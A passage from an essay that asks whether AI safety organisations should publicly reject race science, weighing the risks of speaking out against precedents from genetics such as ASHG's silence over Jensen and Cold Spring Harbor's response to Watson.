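The review's subject matter, though, has moved away from ethics. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues dropped the first four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and left the broader concerns to others, including a new United Nations panel. Roytburg and Miller had complained that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, which describes the 2026 edition better than the 2025 one. The 2026 edition also doesn't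 list the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, among the countries that nominated experts.

Williams would go further and have "humanists" replace effective altruists as leaders. That might reassure people who dislike the movement, but it would replace one outlook with another. A review by experts who disagree is more likely to be impartial.

### Would speaking out make things worse?

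The case against public condemnation is serious. If AI safety organisations keep denouncing race science, people may conclude that it is a particular problem in the field. Researchers may start to avoid legitimate questions about genes or intelligence. Critics who want the field to fail may treat every statement as an admission of guilt and demand another statement. But people who hear an accusation go unanswered may assume it is true.

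ASHG did not answer Jensen while segregationists were citing him, and it has since apologised for such silences. Its failure is a warning against staying silent. Stanford's geneticists did reject William Shockley's claims at the time, and nobody seems to have shown that they suffered for it.

The comparison is imperfect because Jensen and Shockley made claims about genetics, which geneticists were the right people to answer. AI safety researchers have no general duty to correct psychologists, but they have a stronger reason to speak when a leading colleague makes such a claim or one of their own conferences promotes it.

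AI safety researchers could say that there is no good evidence for a genetic racial gap in intelligence without conceding that eugenic ideals drive their work. The Genetics Society of America likewise admitted no guilt in 1976 when it said that the evidence on that question was inconclusive. An apology on behalf of the whole field would concede much more.

Genetics gives only weak support to the fear that statements shut down research. Geneticists at Harvard published their findings on ancient DNA and test scores three years after ASHG's apology. Wu's complaint about a rejected paper on Uyghur ancestry concerns a single unnamed journal. An effective altruist has defended intelligence research because it helps measure the damage done by lead, parasites and iodine deficiency. It does, but someone can reject claims about race and still measure what lead does to children. Rules that let officials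 refuse data because of a study's subject threaten inquiry more than statements do.

Nothing the field does will satisfy bad-faith critics. Forlini reports that opponents on the right already attack effective altruists because some favour open borders or think gender is a social construct. These opponents would probably treat a statement against race science as further proof that the movement is "woke", while critics on the left might call it too little. Even sympathetic readers may find fault, as Resta and Paul did three weeks after ASHG apologised. A statement is still worth making for newcomers, colleagues and officials who have not made up their minds, though no survey has shown that the apologies in genetics increased trust.

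Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's response to James Watson in 2019 is probably the best precedent for AI safety, because it rejected particular remarks by a man the laboratory had honoured without apologising for every geneticist.
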